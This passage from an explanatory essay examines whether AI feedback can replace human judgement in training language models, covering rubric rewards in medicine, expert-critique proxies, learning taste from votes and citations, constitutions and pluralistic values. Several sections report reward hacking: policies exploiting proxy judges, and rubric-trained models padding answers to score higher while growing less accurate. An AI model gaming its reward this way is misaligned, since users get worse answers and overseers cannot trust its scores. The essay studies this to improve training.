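The method extends checkers to longer outputs, but it still needs a source outside the two models to settle each dispute. Wikipedia can be used to check a date of birth but not whether a biography is fair or interesting, and the policy received no reward for either quality.

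### Who should write the criteria?

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) is a large example of expert-written rubrics. According to *Dissecting HealthBench*, 262 physicians from 60 countries developed the benchmark's 48,562 criteria for 5,000 medical conversations, or almost ten per conversation.

Gunjal and colleagues compared rubrics written by physicians with those written by a language model. They trained policies on 3,500 conversations and tested the policies on 1,000 others.

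| Training signal | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4 |
| Judge's mark out of ten | 23.9 |
| Judge's mark out of ten, using a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Model's rubrics, without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8 |
| Model's rubrics, using a reference answer | 35.9 |

The model's rubrics were about as good as the physicians' when it had a reference answer to work from. The rubrics it wrote without one were barely better than asking the judge to compare each output with the reference answer, although Gunjal and colleagues describe even this improvement as significant. Expert knowledge therefore seems to matter more than who writes the rubric. A better model can partly make up for the missing reference answer, since rubrics that GPT-4o wrote without one led to a score of 34.2%.

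Models seem worse at writing negative criteria. In another set of runs, removing these criteria from the model's rubrics left the score unchanged at 37.2%. The researchers suggest that writing a useful penalty requires anticipating serious mistakes, which often takes human intuition and experience. In the warfarin example, a model might omit a penalty for advice to stop the drug.

Even physicians often disagree about whether a reply meets a criterion. OpenAI compared the verdicts of its HealthBench grader, GPT-4.1, with physicians' verdicts using macro F1, which averages performance on "met" and "not met", so a grader can't score well by passing everything. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that the grader scored 0.709 out of 1. Its agreement with physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, the same as physicians' agreement with each other.

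A later check was less favourable to AI graders. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), which adapts HealthBench for Japan, reports that English-language graders scored 0.667 to 0.674 on 52 of the original cases, while physicians scored 0.728 against each other. On the Japanese cases, two physicians' total scores for the same reply differed by 0.235 on average. That difference is larger than the credit a reply in the warfarin example would get for listing the signs that need urgent care.

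Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 verdicts from physicians to find out why they disagree. The physicians split on 22.5% of cases. Differences between physicians, such as some being stricter than others, explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so adjusting for strictness would remove little of the disagreement. Differences between criteria explained 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or was unexplained. Physicians mostly agreed on clearly good and clearly bad replies and split on borderline ones. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, also found disagreement over plausible replies that left details such as emergency thresholds implicit.

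The choice of criterion explained less than 7% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed, so rewording the criteria may not help much. Missing or ambiguous information in the conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, which suggests that developers should write fuller cases. Even so, these problems explained only about 3% of the variation.

### Renewing a judge with expert critiques

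For some work, experts can recognise quality but only have time to read a small share of a model's outputs. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) studied how well models can be trained with a limited number of expert critiques. They trained Qwen3-8B to write stories of about 1,000 words, and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan the first experiment for an AI safety research proposal. For both tasks, a stronger Claude model acted as the expert, writing a detailed critique and giving a score out of 100.

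The everyday grading fell to a proxy, a copy of the policy model with instructions to act as a judge. Because the policy would eventually learn to exploit the proxy, Ye and Benton worked in a cycle:

1. Train the policy on the proxy's scores.
2. Collect new expert critiques of the policy's current outputs.
3. Use the critiques to improve the proxy, then continue training.

When the critiques went into the proxy's prompt, the researchers periodically checked whether the expert's scores had begun to fall, and updated the proxy only if they had. When the proxy was trained on the critiques, they updated it at fixed intervals.

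They first measured how much the policy could gain if the expert scored every output. This took on the order of 100,000 expert judgments and raised the expert's score by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. They then measured the share of this gain that each cheaper method recovered:

share recovered = (score reached − starting score) / (score with full expert grading − starting score)

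An improvement of 31 points on stories, for example, recovers about 80%.

| Proxy | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 8% | 39% |
| Rubrics based on the critiques | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert judgments | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Further training on the critiques | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer, or 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

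A strong model wrote the rubrics after reading ten outputs with the expert's critiques and the proxy's grades. The rubrics were meant to bring the proxy's grading closer to the expert's. They helped with stories, but nearly all the benefit came from the first update. On research plans, they did no better than the original instructions. Once a policy had learned to exploit the proxy, changing the proxy's prompt did little to fix its grading.

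Training the proxy on the critiques worked much better, but only when they included the written reasons. A proxy trained only on the expert's scores began to mislead the policy within 200 steps of every update. One trained only on the written criticism learned as much as one trained on both. This is encouraging for work with people, who may find it easier to explain what is wrong with a story than to give it 63 out of 100.

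New critiques also mattered. When the researchers restarted story training with proxies from different stages of the cycle, those trained on critiques of later outputs recovered the whole gain, but the one whose training covered only the starting model's stories did not.

The method saves work but still requires a lot of it. For stories, the successful version that needed the least feedback began with 3,000 critiques and added 1,500 at each update. At ten minutes each, the first batch alone would take a person 500 hours. Training on much smaller batches made the proxy agree less with the expert than it had before. The results come from two tasks, with one or two runs per method, and no human expert took part. Ye and Benton acknowledge that real experts' preferences are more complicated than a language model's.

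### What a list leaves out

A reply can satisfy every criterion and still fail as a whole. It might warn a patient against ibuprofen in its first paragraph and recommend ibuprofen in its last. A judge checking only for the warning would find it, and the reply would lose no points unless another criterion covered contradictions. Similarly, a story can have a vivid setting, distinct characters and a surprising ending that don't fit together.

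A model can learn to exploit gaps in a rubric during training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a model before and after rubric training on medical questions. Three leading AI judges using the rubrics preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but AI judges without the rubrics preferred the original model on 78.4%. The trained model could gain points by including more of what the rubrics rewarded, even as its answers became less accurate, relevant or concise.

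The judge in that training run was already strong, and a better one would not have solved this. The paper separates two problems: a weak judge credits an answer for criteria it hasn't met, while an incomplete rubric rewards the wrong answer even when the judge marks every criterion correctly. Stronger judges reduced the first problem but did not remove the second. However, AI models also gave the verdicts without rubrics, and people might not have preferred the original model as often.

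Viswanathan and colleagues had the same difficulty in their first experiments. Their policy sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer, apparently because an overview touched on many of the criteria. Someone had to notice this fault before they could fix it by adding a requirement to every checklist that the response address the request directly, without needless material and in a suitable tone.

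Other methods try to find new faults during training. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) compares answers from the current policy with those from a reference policy and turns the differences into extra criteria. This improved results by up to 8% over fixed rubrics. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises criteria in response to the policy's errors while trying to preserve what the original rubric required. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for faults before training starts, which could prevent a policy from learning bad behavior but can't catch faults that appear only later.

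*Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random selection of the existing criteria at each training step, so the policy can't tailor its answers to one fixed list. It also checks whether the policy is exploiting its judge by having a stronger judge from another model family regrade the answers every 20 steps and measuring how many criteria only the training judge marks as met. Neither technique makes up for a criterion missing from the rubric, because both use only the criteria already written.

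*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes handling the trade-offs in the warfarin example by grouping criteria that must all be met. A developer could award the five points only if a reply warns against ibuprofen and doesn't tell the patient to stop warfarin. The dangerous reply would then score 0.3, while the bare warning would still score 0.5. The reply that never mentions the danger of ibuprofen would also still score 0.5, unless the developer had thought to make that warning a condition for the other points.

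## Can taste be learned from AI feedback?

Two poems can meet the same rubric equally well even when one is much better. Choosing the better one takes what people usually call taste, and under the strong form of the claim, people are still needed for this. But taste includes several abilities, and a model would need different data to learn each one.

### Four meanings of taste

| Meaning of taste | Labels a model could learn from |
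|---|---|
| Predicting what most people like | Verdicts from many people, such as votes |
| Predicting what one person likes | That person's own verdicts, with other people's as a starting point |
| Predicting what trained critics rate highly | Critics' verdicts, such as paid ratings or prizes |
| Setting a new standard that others come to accept | None when the work appears |

A reward model can learn to predict the verdicts of the public, one person or a group of critics. A work that sets a new standard has no such verdicts at first, because the people whose opinions would count haven't accepted it yet.

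These meanings can conflict. In *LLMs don't have Taste Buds*, Moussa (2026) recalls a 1996 documentary in which Steve Jobs complained that Microsoft had no taste. Microsoft had most of the personal computer market by then, so many people were choosing its products, but Jobs meant that the company lacked original ideas and brought little culture into what it made.

### Predicting votes for stories

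The most data exists for popular taste, because websites record it. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) uses a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to prompts and vote for the ones they like. A judge sees two stories and must pick the one that got more votes. The test contains 2,480 pairs, and another 43,827 are available for training.

The votes first had to be corrected for timing and length. Earlier stories have more time to collect votes, so the researchers kept only pairs in which the later story won. The longer story won 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until length no longer predicted the winner. Small reward models trained on 395,000 and 1.03 million less carefully filtered pairs levelled off at 65% and 70% accuracy and were less accurate than a model trained on the cleaned set.

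Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best judge without special training, matched 73% of the votes. Llama 3.1-8B matched 58% of them, but a reward model built on a Llama model of the same size reached 78% after training on the votes. So a small model trained on the votes predicted popular taste better than a much stronger model without that training.

Training a model to explain its choice before giving it lowered accuracy to 72%. The explanations came from GPT-4.1 and may have had little to do with why Reddit users voted as they did. That could explain why the result seems to conflict with Ye and Benton's experiment, in which written critiques taught a story judge more than scores did.

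Fein and colleagues also tested their reward model on new stories. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model picked the best and worst of each set. 46 crowd workers compared these pairs, with 10 to 13 people judging each one. They chose the story the reward model had picked as best 57% of the time and the other story 41% of the time. Claude's choices matched the workers' no better than chance.

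This is a modest result, given that the two stories came from opposite ends of a ranking of 64. The crowd workers may have had different tastes from Reddit's users, who are more often male, educated and middle-aged than the general population. People may also vote for reasons unrelated to the writing. Nobody trained a story-writing model on this reward model, so the study can't show how quickly one would learn to exploit it.

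### Trained readers and other readers

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared the tastes of experts and ordinary readers. Three AI models and 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie.

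At first, the models and the writers worked from the same instructions, which contained 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and an outline of the content. The researchers then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors, using that author's complete works. The MFA writers and 516 college-educated general readers made 10,920 judgements comparing human and AI passages, without knowing which was which. No MFA writer judged their own work.

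The paper reports odds ratios, which can make preferences look more lopsided than they were. For a choice between two passages,

odds ratio = (share choosing AI / share choosing human)²

An odds ratio of 8.16 therefore means that readers chose the AI passage 74% of the time, not eight times out of nine. The table gives all results as percentages; those for models given only instructions were calculated from the odds ratios.

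| AI passage | Question | MFA readers choosing AI (%) | General readers choosing AI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | Which is closer to the author's style? | 29 | 51 |
| Instructions only | Which is better written? | 27 | 57 |
| Trained on the author's books | Which is closer to the author's style? | 74 | 80 |
| Trained on the author's books | Which is better written? | 58 | 70 |

When the models had only instructions, the experts and the general readers disagreed about which passages were better written. A reward model trained on the general readers' choices would have rewarded writing that the experts disliked. The experts also agreed with each other more about writing quality, scoring 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, while the general readers scored 0.08. One general reader's label is therefore a poor guide to what another will like, even when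 the average over hundreds of readers is fairly stable.

After the models were trained on the books, both groups preferred the AI passages. The experts had tended to reject passages that an AI detector flagged, partly because those passages were full of clichés. The detector flagged 97% of the first set of AI passages but only 3% of those from the models trained on books. Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite a blind New York Times quiz in which more than 86,000 readers showed a small preference for AI writing (54%).

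This is strong evidence that a model can produce short passages that suit expert taste, although the comparison used only 30 passages from the specially trained models, one per author. It isn't evidence that AI feedback can teach taste, because the training used no AI judge or reward. The improvement came from books by authors whom publishers, critics and prize juries had already approved, and the task was to imitate an existing style.

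### Design, and the companies that sell judgement

Professional training doesn't always produce agreement. *TASTE* (2026) measured how similarly designers ranked AI-generated graphics on nine qualities. They agreed about as much as people do about sushi and films, and much less than people do about which AI-generated images look best. The work was also expensive. Contra Labs, which ran the study as market research, paid the designers about $90 an hour on average, and each worked about 13 or 16 hours over a week.

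A single preference score also can't show whether people liked an image's idea, its layout or something else. *DesignTaste* (2026), which makes this point, compares AI designs with award-winning works on five dimensions instead.

Another approach is to have programs check as much as they can. *Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training a small code model in environments that make taste "checkable in layers". For example, a program can easily check whether the text on a web page contrasts enough with its background. But Exame's *Com US$ 18,5 mi, startup brasileira quer ensinar bom gosto a IAs* (2026), an article about the start-up Taste Labs, points out that a site can work perfectly and still look generic.

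The company Taste Labs treats taste as a form of pattern recognition. According to the Greek business site Newmoney, it breaks designs into elements such as typography, colour, motion and proportion. A network of about 1,000 creative professionals, whom it calls Tastemakers, then rates AI models' work. Taste Labs has raised $18.5 million and reportedly earns tens of millions of dollars in revenue, with leading AI laboratories among its clients.

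If Taste Labs is right, a model can learn to recognise good design, but somebody has to tell it which examples are good. The company sells those judgements, so it benefits if laboratories believe that taste can be learned and that experts must teach it. Its revenue shows that clients want the judgements, but not whether models trained on them produce better designs.

Edwin Chen has a similar interest, since his company, Surge AI, sells human data and evaluations to AI laboratories and has passed $1 billion in annual revenue. The notes to his Lenny's Newsletter interview, *The 100-person AI lab that became Anthropic and Google's secret weapon*, include the claims that benchmarks push AI in the wrong direction and that taste and human judgement shape which models lead the industry. This is plausible for work like the goldfish poem, which no checklist fully captures.

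Moussa, who is an artist and doesn't sell training data, also thinks that work made to satisfy a checklist comes out generic and hollow. He says he can hardly put his own taste into words and asks how anyone could encode it. This is a problem for rubrics, but less of a problem for comparisons, because a person can choose between two designs without explaining why. Reward models learned from the votes in *LitBench* even though the votes came with no reasons.

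### Citations as labels

Researchers use "taste" to mean a sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li et al., 2026) measures it by citations. It mentions David Hume's argument that a standard of taste can emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges, and treats citations as the scientific community's verdict on a paper.

The training data consisted of 720,341 pairs of papers, drawn from 2.1 million. Both papers in a pair came from the same field and period, but one had significantly more citations. A model read both titles and abstracts, reasoned about them and predicted which paper had more citations. It was trained with GRPO and earned a reward for each correct prediction. A checker can score these predictions, but the correct answers are still human judgements, which thousands of researchers supplied for free by deciding what to cite.

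The table shows the results for Qwen3-30B. A prediction counted only if the model gave it with the papers in both orders.

| What the model had to predict | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, main test | 69.7 | 82.7 |
| Citations of papers from 2025, after the training data ended | 71.7 | 83.1 |
| Peer reviewers' scores at a machine-learning conference | 76.8 | 88.5 |
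| Online attention | 78.1 | 86.3 |

The model also improved on pairs of papers linked to the same academic, so it had learned more than which authors or universities tend to get cited. But GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the main test without this training. A strong general model may already have learned most of what it could get from citation data for this task, though it learned this from text people wrote. The pairs were also easier than many real choices, because one paper in each pair had clearly more citations.

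Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of the judge to train a model to propose research ideas. For each request, the model wrote several ideas, and the judge compared every pair. Each idea's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won. In a group of eight, an idea that beat five of the other seven would receive a reward of 5/7.

Three other AI models chose the trained model's ideas over the original model's 81.5% of the time. When the reward came from a judge with no citation training, the figure was still 73.0%. So AI feedback produced most of the improvement without the citation labels, but only as measured by other AI judges. Nobody carried out the ideas, so they may only have sounded more important.

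Citations are also an imperfect measure of taste. They favour fashionable topics, and some influential papers are rarely cited at first. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) instead uses the journal that accepted a paper as the label, because citations arrive late and partly reflect the journal's prestige. This label is available sooner, but it also comes from people, in this case the journal's editors and referees.

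### One researcher's preferences

Two scientists can agree about a proposal's strengths and still disagree about whether it is worth doing. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, handled this by having a language model score proposals on six criteria, including novelty and generality, and then estimating how much each researcher cared about each criterion. In its simplest form, their method computes

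preference for A over B = sum of (weight × difference in score)

Suppose proposal A scores two points higher than B on novelty and one point lower on generality. A researcher who gives both criteria a weight of 1 prefers A, because 2 − 1 = 1. A researcher who instead gives generality a weight of 3 prefers B, because 2 − 3 = −1. Two researchers in the study made opposite choices between the same proposals. The full method adds rules for preferences that fixed weights can't capture.

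Seven quantum researchers each compared 15 pairs of proposals to train the system and ten more to test it. The system scored 0.693 out of 1 on a measure that gave more weight to confident choices and counted a prediction as correct only if it was right with the two proposals in either order. GPT-5.5 scored 0.479 when given the same 15 comparisons in its prompt.

But most of this success didn't come from the researchers' own comparisons. Without them, the system scored 0.680, and with only 70 test pairs, that difference amounts to about one pair. The system started from general preferences supplied by a panel of language models that could see later evidence about the research. With a smaller model, 15 comparisons helped more, raising the score from 0.538 to 0.613. Fan and colleagues therefore show that AI feedback can provide a useful first guess at a scientist's taste, and that individual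 tastes differ, but 15 comparisons may be too few to learn much about one person.

### Why average preferences make outputs alike

A developer who trains one model for everyone usually has to combine different tastes into one reward. Averaging the two researchers' weights in the example would give proposals A and B the same score, although neither researcher thinks they are equally good. In reinforcement learning, averaging can also make a model's outputs less varied.

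Suppose that, when comparing two metaphors, 60% of readers prefer "time is a river" to "time is a pickpocket". Under the reward model formula in the first section, the river earns about 0.4 more reward. If training runs until the policy settles, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting model, the result is

new odds of river = old odds × e^(reward gap / β)

If the policy starts by using both metaphors equally often and β is 1, it ends up using the river 60% of the time, which matches the share of readers who prefer it. If β is 0.1, it uses the river 98% of the time, so the 40% of readers who prefer the pickpocket almost never see it. Without any penalty, it always uses the river.

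Human labels can cause this as easily as AI labels, but an AI judge may make it worse. People's choices vary, which keeps the reward gap small. A judge that picks the river in 95% of comparisons creates a gap of 2.9, and the policy uses the river 95% of the time even when β is 1.

Averaging ratings also favours safe work. If half of readers give a story 5 out of 5 and the other half give it 1, its average is 3, so it ranks below a story that everyone rates 3.5. The novelist Vauhini Vara, whom Chakrabarty and colleagues quote, describes ChatGPT's voice as "polite, predictable, inoffensive, upbeat".

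In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) looked for such sameness in models' answers. They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real conversations and had each model answer 100 of them 50 times each. A program rated how similar the answers were, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of model-request pairs, the model's own answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases when advertising phone cases.

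In the best-known example from Jiang and colleagues, 25 models wrote metaphors about time. Most compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. The researchers don't claim to know why the answers were so similar. Training on averaged preferences could contribute, but so could similar training data or training on other models' outputs.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that this evidence is weaker than it looks. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they will seem similar even if their ideas differ. Among pairs of answers with different ideas, 20% to 32% still scored above 0.8 for similarity. The pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so topic and format don't explain all of the similarity, but nobody has measured how similar people's answers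 would be.

Their own test of 15 newer models produced 750 metaphors about time. The river appeared in 80.5% of them, the pickpocket in 16.4% and the weaver in 13.6%, as some answers offered more than one metaphor. Answers about time were also among the least varied across the 12 topics they tried. Changing the prompt reliably increased variety, so the models hadn't lost the less common ideas altogether.

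AI judges may add to the sameness because they are less reliable where tastes differ. Jiang and colleagues gathered 31,250 human verdicts, with 25 people judging each answer or pair of answers. Scores from reward models and AI judges matched average human ratings less closely when people disagreed or when the answers were about equally good. Some of this mismatch is expected, because much of the difference between answers with nearly the same average rating is chance. But if a reward model scores one of two equally popular answers higher, training will favour that answer for no good reason.

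### New standards and old labels

Tastes change, but the experiments suggest that labels can stay useful for a while. The reward models in *LitBench* were trained on stories posted before 2023 and predicted votes on later ones. The citation judge was as accurate on papers from 2025 as on older ones. However, these tests measure average accuracy, and work that changes a field's standards is too rare to affect an average much.

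That kind of work is also where old labels are most likely to be wrong. A judge trained on early citation counts would learn to give low scores to papers whose importance people recognised only years later. If a policy wrote a poem in a style that readers would eventually love, a judge trained on past preferences might well score it low, and reinforcement learning would then make such poems rarer. The hexagon problem described earlier avoids this difficulty because a program can immediately check whether a new arrangement is better. Nobody has an equivalent test for a new style, and none of these experiments shows a model setting a standard that people came to accept.

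The evidence suggests that models can learn to predict what groups of people already like, sometimes well enough to write passages that experts prefer to other experts' work. But they learn these preferences from people, through votes, citations, published books or paid ratings. Even a model used as a judge without special training has learned from human writing. Developers can often avoid paying annotators for every label, because people already express many of their preferences in everyday life.

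Reward models will still need new human judgments, partly because AI output changes what people like. Exame reports that people now look for dashes, exaggerated colours and strangely moving hands as signs that AI made something. Readers who once didn't mind dashes may now find them irritating, but a reward model trained on their old choices would not reflect that change.

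## Can AI feedback supply values?

Values were among the first things developers tried to teach with AI feedback, although under the strong claim, people supply them. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) used AI labels to make a chatbot less harmful and kept human labels for making it helpful.

### Sixteen principles

The training had two stages. In the first, a model that already followed instructions answered requests meant to provoke harmful replies. When asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, for example, it recommended an app. The researchers then had the model criticise its answer and rewrite it. The criticism was that hacking is an invasion of privacy, and the new answer advised against it. Each request went through four rounds of criticism and rewriting, and each round used one of sixteen written principles, drawn at random. The researchers then trained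 another model to imitate the rewritten answers.

The second stage was the reinforcement learning from AI feedback described in the first section. Its reward model learned from the AI judge's harmlessness labels and from human helpfulness labels. The table shows how much of the material came from people.

| Material | From people | From models |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | 16 | 0 |
| Requests meant to provoke harm | 42,496 | 631,477 |
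| Requests for ordinary help | 135,296 | 474,300 |
| Labels for harmlessness | 0 | 182,831 |
| Labels for helpfulness | 135,296 | 0 |
| Comparisons to test the finished models | 18,409 | 0 |

People stopped labelling harmful answers, but they still wrote the principles that replaced those labels. Bai and colleagues say they chose the principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way for research, and that a larger group should rewrite them.

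Crowd workers judged the new models less harmful than models trained on human labels alone, at the same level of helpfulness. But the comparison wasn't quite fair to the human labels, because the people who produced them had worked from different instructions. They had only looked for harm, which rewarded evasive answers such as "I can't answer that". For the final tests, the researchers told the crowd workers to prefer answers that explained the objection. Written principles make such a change easier, because developers can revise them and have a model produce new labels instead of paying people for new ones.

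People also had to notice when the principles led to bad answers. After too much training, the model became preachy and told users who asked about racism or terrorism that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers improved its answers by rewriting some principles to discourage accusatory replies.

### Who writes the principles now?

The written input has become much longer since 2022. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of principles for Claude with a long document that also explains the reasons behind them. Mor, Abend and colleagues put its length at 84 pages in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. Longer documents can give developers finer control. According to a review in *C3AI* (2025), earlier research found that a few general principles about the good of humanity made a model relatively harmless, but specific principles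 steered the details of its behaviour better.

Anthropic's staff wrote *Claude's Constitution* with help from outside experts in fields such as law, philosophy and theology. They also asked earlier Claude models for comments, and the document lists several models among its contributors. AI feedback has therefore begun to influence the principles themselves, although Anthropic decides what goes in.

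Claude then uses the document to produce training data, including conversations, answers and rankings of possible responses. The rankings are AI labels, as in 2022. Some of this training seems to teach Claude the text itself. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) describes how Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite much of an earlier version, even though the text was not in the model's instructions. Anthropic confirmed that it had used that version in training.

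OpenAI has a similar document called the Model Spec. Any employee can propose changes, dozens have written parts of it, and a group from several departments approves the final text. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the spec is written mainly for people, whereas Anthropic writes mainly for Claude. OpenAI gives less detail about training. It treats the Model Spec as a description of the behaviour it wants, and says that different kinds of behaviour, such as personality and safety limits, often need different training methods.

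Neither company claims that its models always behave as the documents describe. In 2025, *C3AI* pointed out that nobody had tested how well a model follows each principle in its constitution. OpenAI has since released a set of tests that covers as many statements in the Model Spec as possible.

### Accuracy and authority

People might be needed for two reasons. The first is accuracy, because a model may be wrong about what people value. The second is authority, because even if a model correctly predicts what people would choose, they have not made that choice themselves.

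If a polling company could predict the result of every referendum perfectly, most people would still want to hold the referendums. Unlike a poll, voting gives people a chance to hear arguments and change their minds, and it makes the result their own decision.

OpenAI says that some rules in its Model Spec make up for the limits of its models. One was that models should show their working before answering difficult calculations, which newer models learn to do through reinforcement learning. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the August 2026 update to the Spec removed outdated guidance for older models and clarified the rules on how models should relate to teenagers. A better model needs less advice about arithmetic, but parents, teenagers and companies may want different things from a chatbot, and greater intelligence doesn't settle whose wishes should count. OpenAI similarly writes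 that "intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make".

One objection is that people could let a model make such choices, just as they already let doctors choose treatments and members of parliament vote on laws. This is a good argument when the person affected has agreed to delegate the choice, as when someone asks a chatbot to pick a film and can ignore the answer. But users don't choose the AI judge that shapes a chatbot's behaviour, and they can't vote it out. They can switch to another company's chatbot or, in OpenAI's case, override many of the default settings. Those options may be enough for questions of tone, but the argument is less convincing for rules that users can't change, or for answers that affect people who never used the product.

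Another objection is that annotators had no special authority either. The 40 contractors who worked on InstructGPT were neither elected nor representative of its users. This is true, and it weakens the case for human annotation. If the contractors' labels had no authority, developers lose none by replacing them with an AI judge, and may even gain some. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate written principles far more easily than the private choices of crowd workers. The argument from authority is therefore a reason for people to control the principles, and to be able to challenge and change them, but not to label each answer.

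Accurate predictions of people's preferences don't settle what to do when those preferences conflict. Someone still has to decide that, even if all that matters is giving people what they prefer. Some people who hold that view would reject the argument from authority altogether, because a perfect prediction of people's preferences would be as good as asking them.

### How well do models predict people's judgements?

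AI judges do fairly well on clear cases. Bai and colleagues wrote 438 pairs of answers in which one was more helpful, honest or harmless. Their largest models, when allowed to reason first, picked the better answer almost as well as reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. But the researchers had decided which answer in each pair was better, so the test measured agreement with one company's staff.

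OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) covered a wider group and harder questions. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed five to 20 requests, chosen because people might disagree about the best response, and ranked four answers to each one. When GPT-5 Thinking ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

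The judge was applying OpenAI's rules, not guessing what the participants would say, so the 80% figure isn't a pure test of prediction. Its earlier training on human preferences probably also affected how the judge read the rules. All the participants read English, and about a third lived in the United States, so the result may not hold for other groups.

The available evidence on particular countries is older. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) compared models' answers to opinion surveys with those of people in Japan, the United States and Germany. They measured the distance between the two sets of answers, where 0 means that each answer was as common in one set as in the other. The table shows the distances before and after developers trained the models to be useful assistants.

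| Model | Japan | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.47 → 0.57 | 0.43 → 0.56 | 0.46 → 0.57 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.40 → 0.55 | 0.37 → 0.53 | 0.39 → 0.55 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.33 → 0.51 | 0.36 → 0.52 | 0.35 → 0.51 |

For comparison, the distance between Japanese and American people was 0.26. The models were further than that from each of the three countries. Post-training moved them even further from all three by similar amounts, so it didn't make them more American.

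Training seems mainly to have made the models' answers less varied. If people split 60 to 40 on a question and a model always gives the more popular answer, the distance is between 0.4 and 0.5, depending on which logarithm the formula uses. A model can therefore have a large distance because it never gives the minority's answer, even if it always gives the majority's answer correctly. Other studies that Sorensen and colleagues cite did find that many models lean towards the views of people who are male, white, American, liberal and wealthy.

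These models are several generations old, and the surveys recorded their default opinions. A current model might do much better if a developer asked it to predict how people in Japan would answer. But a model can predict correctly for the wrong reasons. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested whether models followed different organisations' ways of making decisions. In one area, models were about equally accurate in their final decisions even though they differed greatly in how well they followed the process. An AI judge that reaches correct decisions without following the process could pass a test against human labels and still go wrong on new cases.

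### When 60% prefer one answer

In most labelling, developers treat disagreement as noise. If some annotators say that the primes below 20 add up to 77 and others say 75, somebody has made a mistake, and more careful annotators will help. But people often disagree about values without anyone having made a mistake, and then more careful annotators won't resolve the disagreement.

Suppose a user asks whether to tell his dying grandmother that he has left her religion. Among people who might ask this, 60% prefer an answer that advises honesty, and 40% prefer one that advises sparing her the news. If 101 annotators vote on the better answer, honesty wins about 98% of the time. That many votes make the label a very reliable measure, but only of what the majority wants, because the other 40% haven't made an error that voting could correct.

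A policy trained on these majority labels gives nearly everyone the majority's choice. It matches the labels almost perfectly, but 40% of users get an answer they didn't want.

The same people may also lose every time. Suppose there are ten such questions, each split 60 to 40. If people's answers to one question don't predict their answers to the others, as may often happen with taste, most people get their preferred answer to about six of the ten. If religious belief decides all ten, 60% of people get every answer they want and 40% get none. The average is six out of ten in both cases, so a developer who looks only at average satisfaction can't tell the two cases apart.

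### Three ways to serve more than one group

Sorensen and colleagues describe three ways in which a model could reflect different values.

An Overton pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions a society finds acceptable. For the grandmother question, the model would explain the case for honesty and the case for silence. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to do this, where an earlier system combined several models that each represented a community. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that long answers often include a few perspectives anyway. Deciding which answers are reasonable is difficult. If the range is too wide, the model may present a fringe belief as the equal of a well-supported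 one.

A steerable model adapts to the values of a particular person or group. If a user says his family puts peace before candour, the model can advise him to say nothing. In principle, this could give every user the answer they want. Developers can train separate reward models for different users, or use methods that learn a group's preferences from a few examples. They still have to decide which values a user may choose, since few people would want a model to adopt a violent extremist's. A model that guesses a user's values from nationality or religion may also rely on stereotypes.

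A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as people in some population would. It would recommend honesty to 60% of users at random and silence to the rest. This is useful for simulating a survey, but it is a poor way to give advice:

share of users who get the answer they prefer = 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

That is worse than the 60% who are satisfied when everyone gets the majority's answer.

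AI feedback can help with all three. For example, a judge can check whether an answer covers both sides or fits the values a user has described. But the developer has to specify which of these they want.

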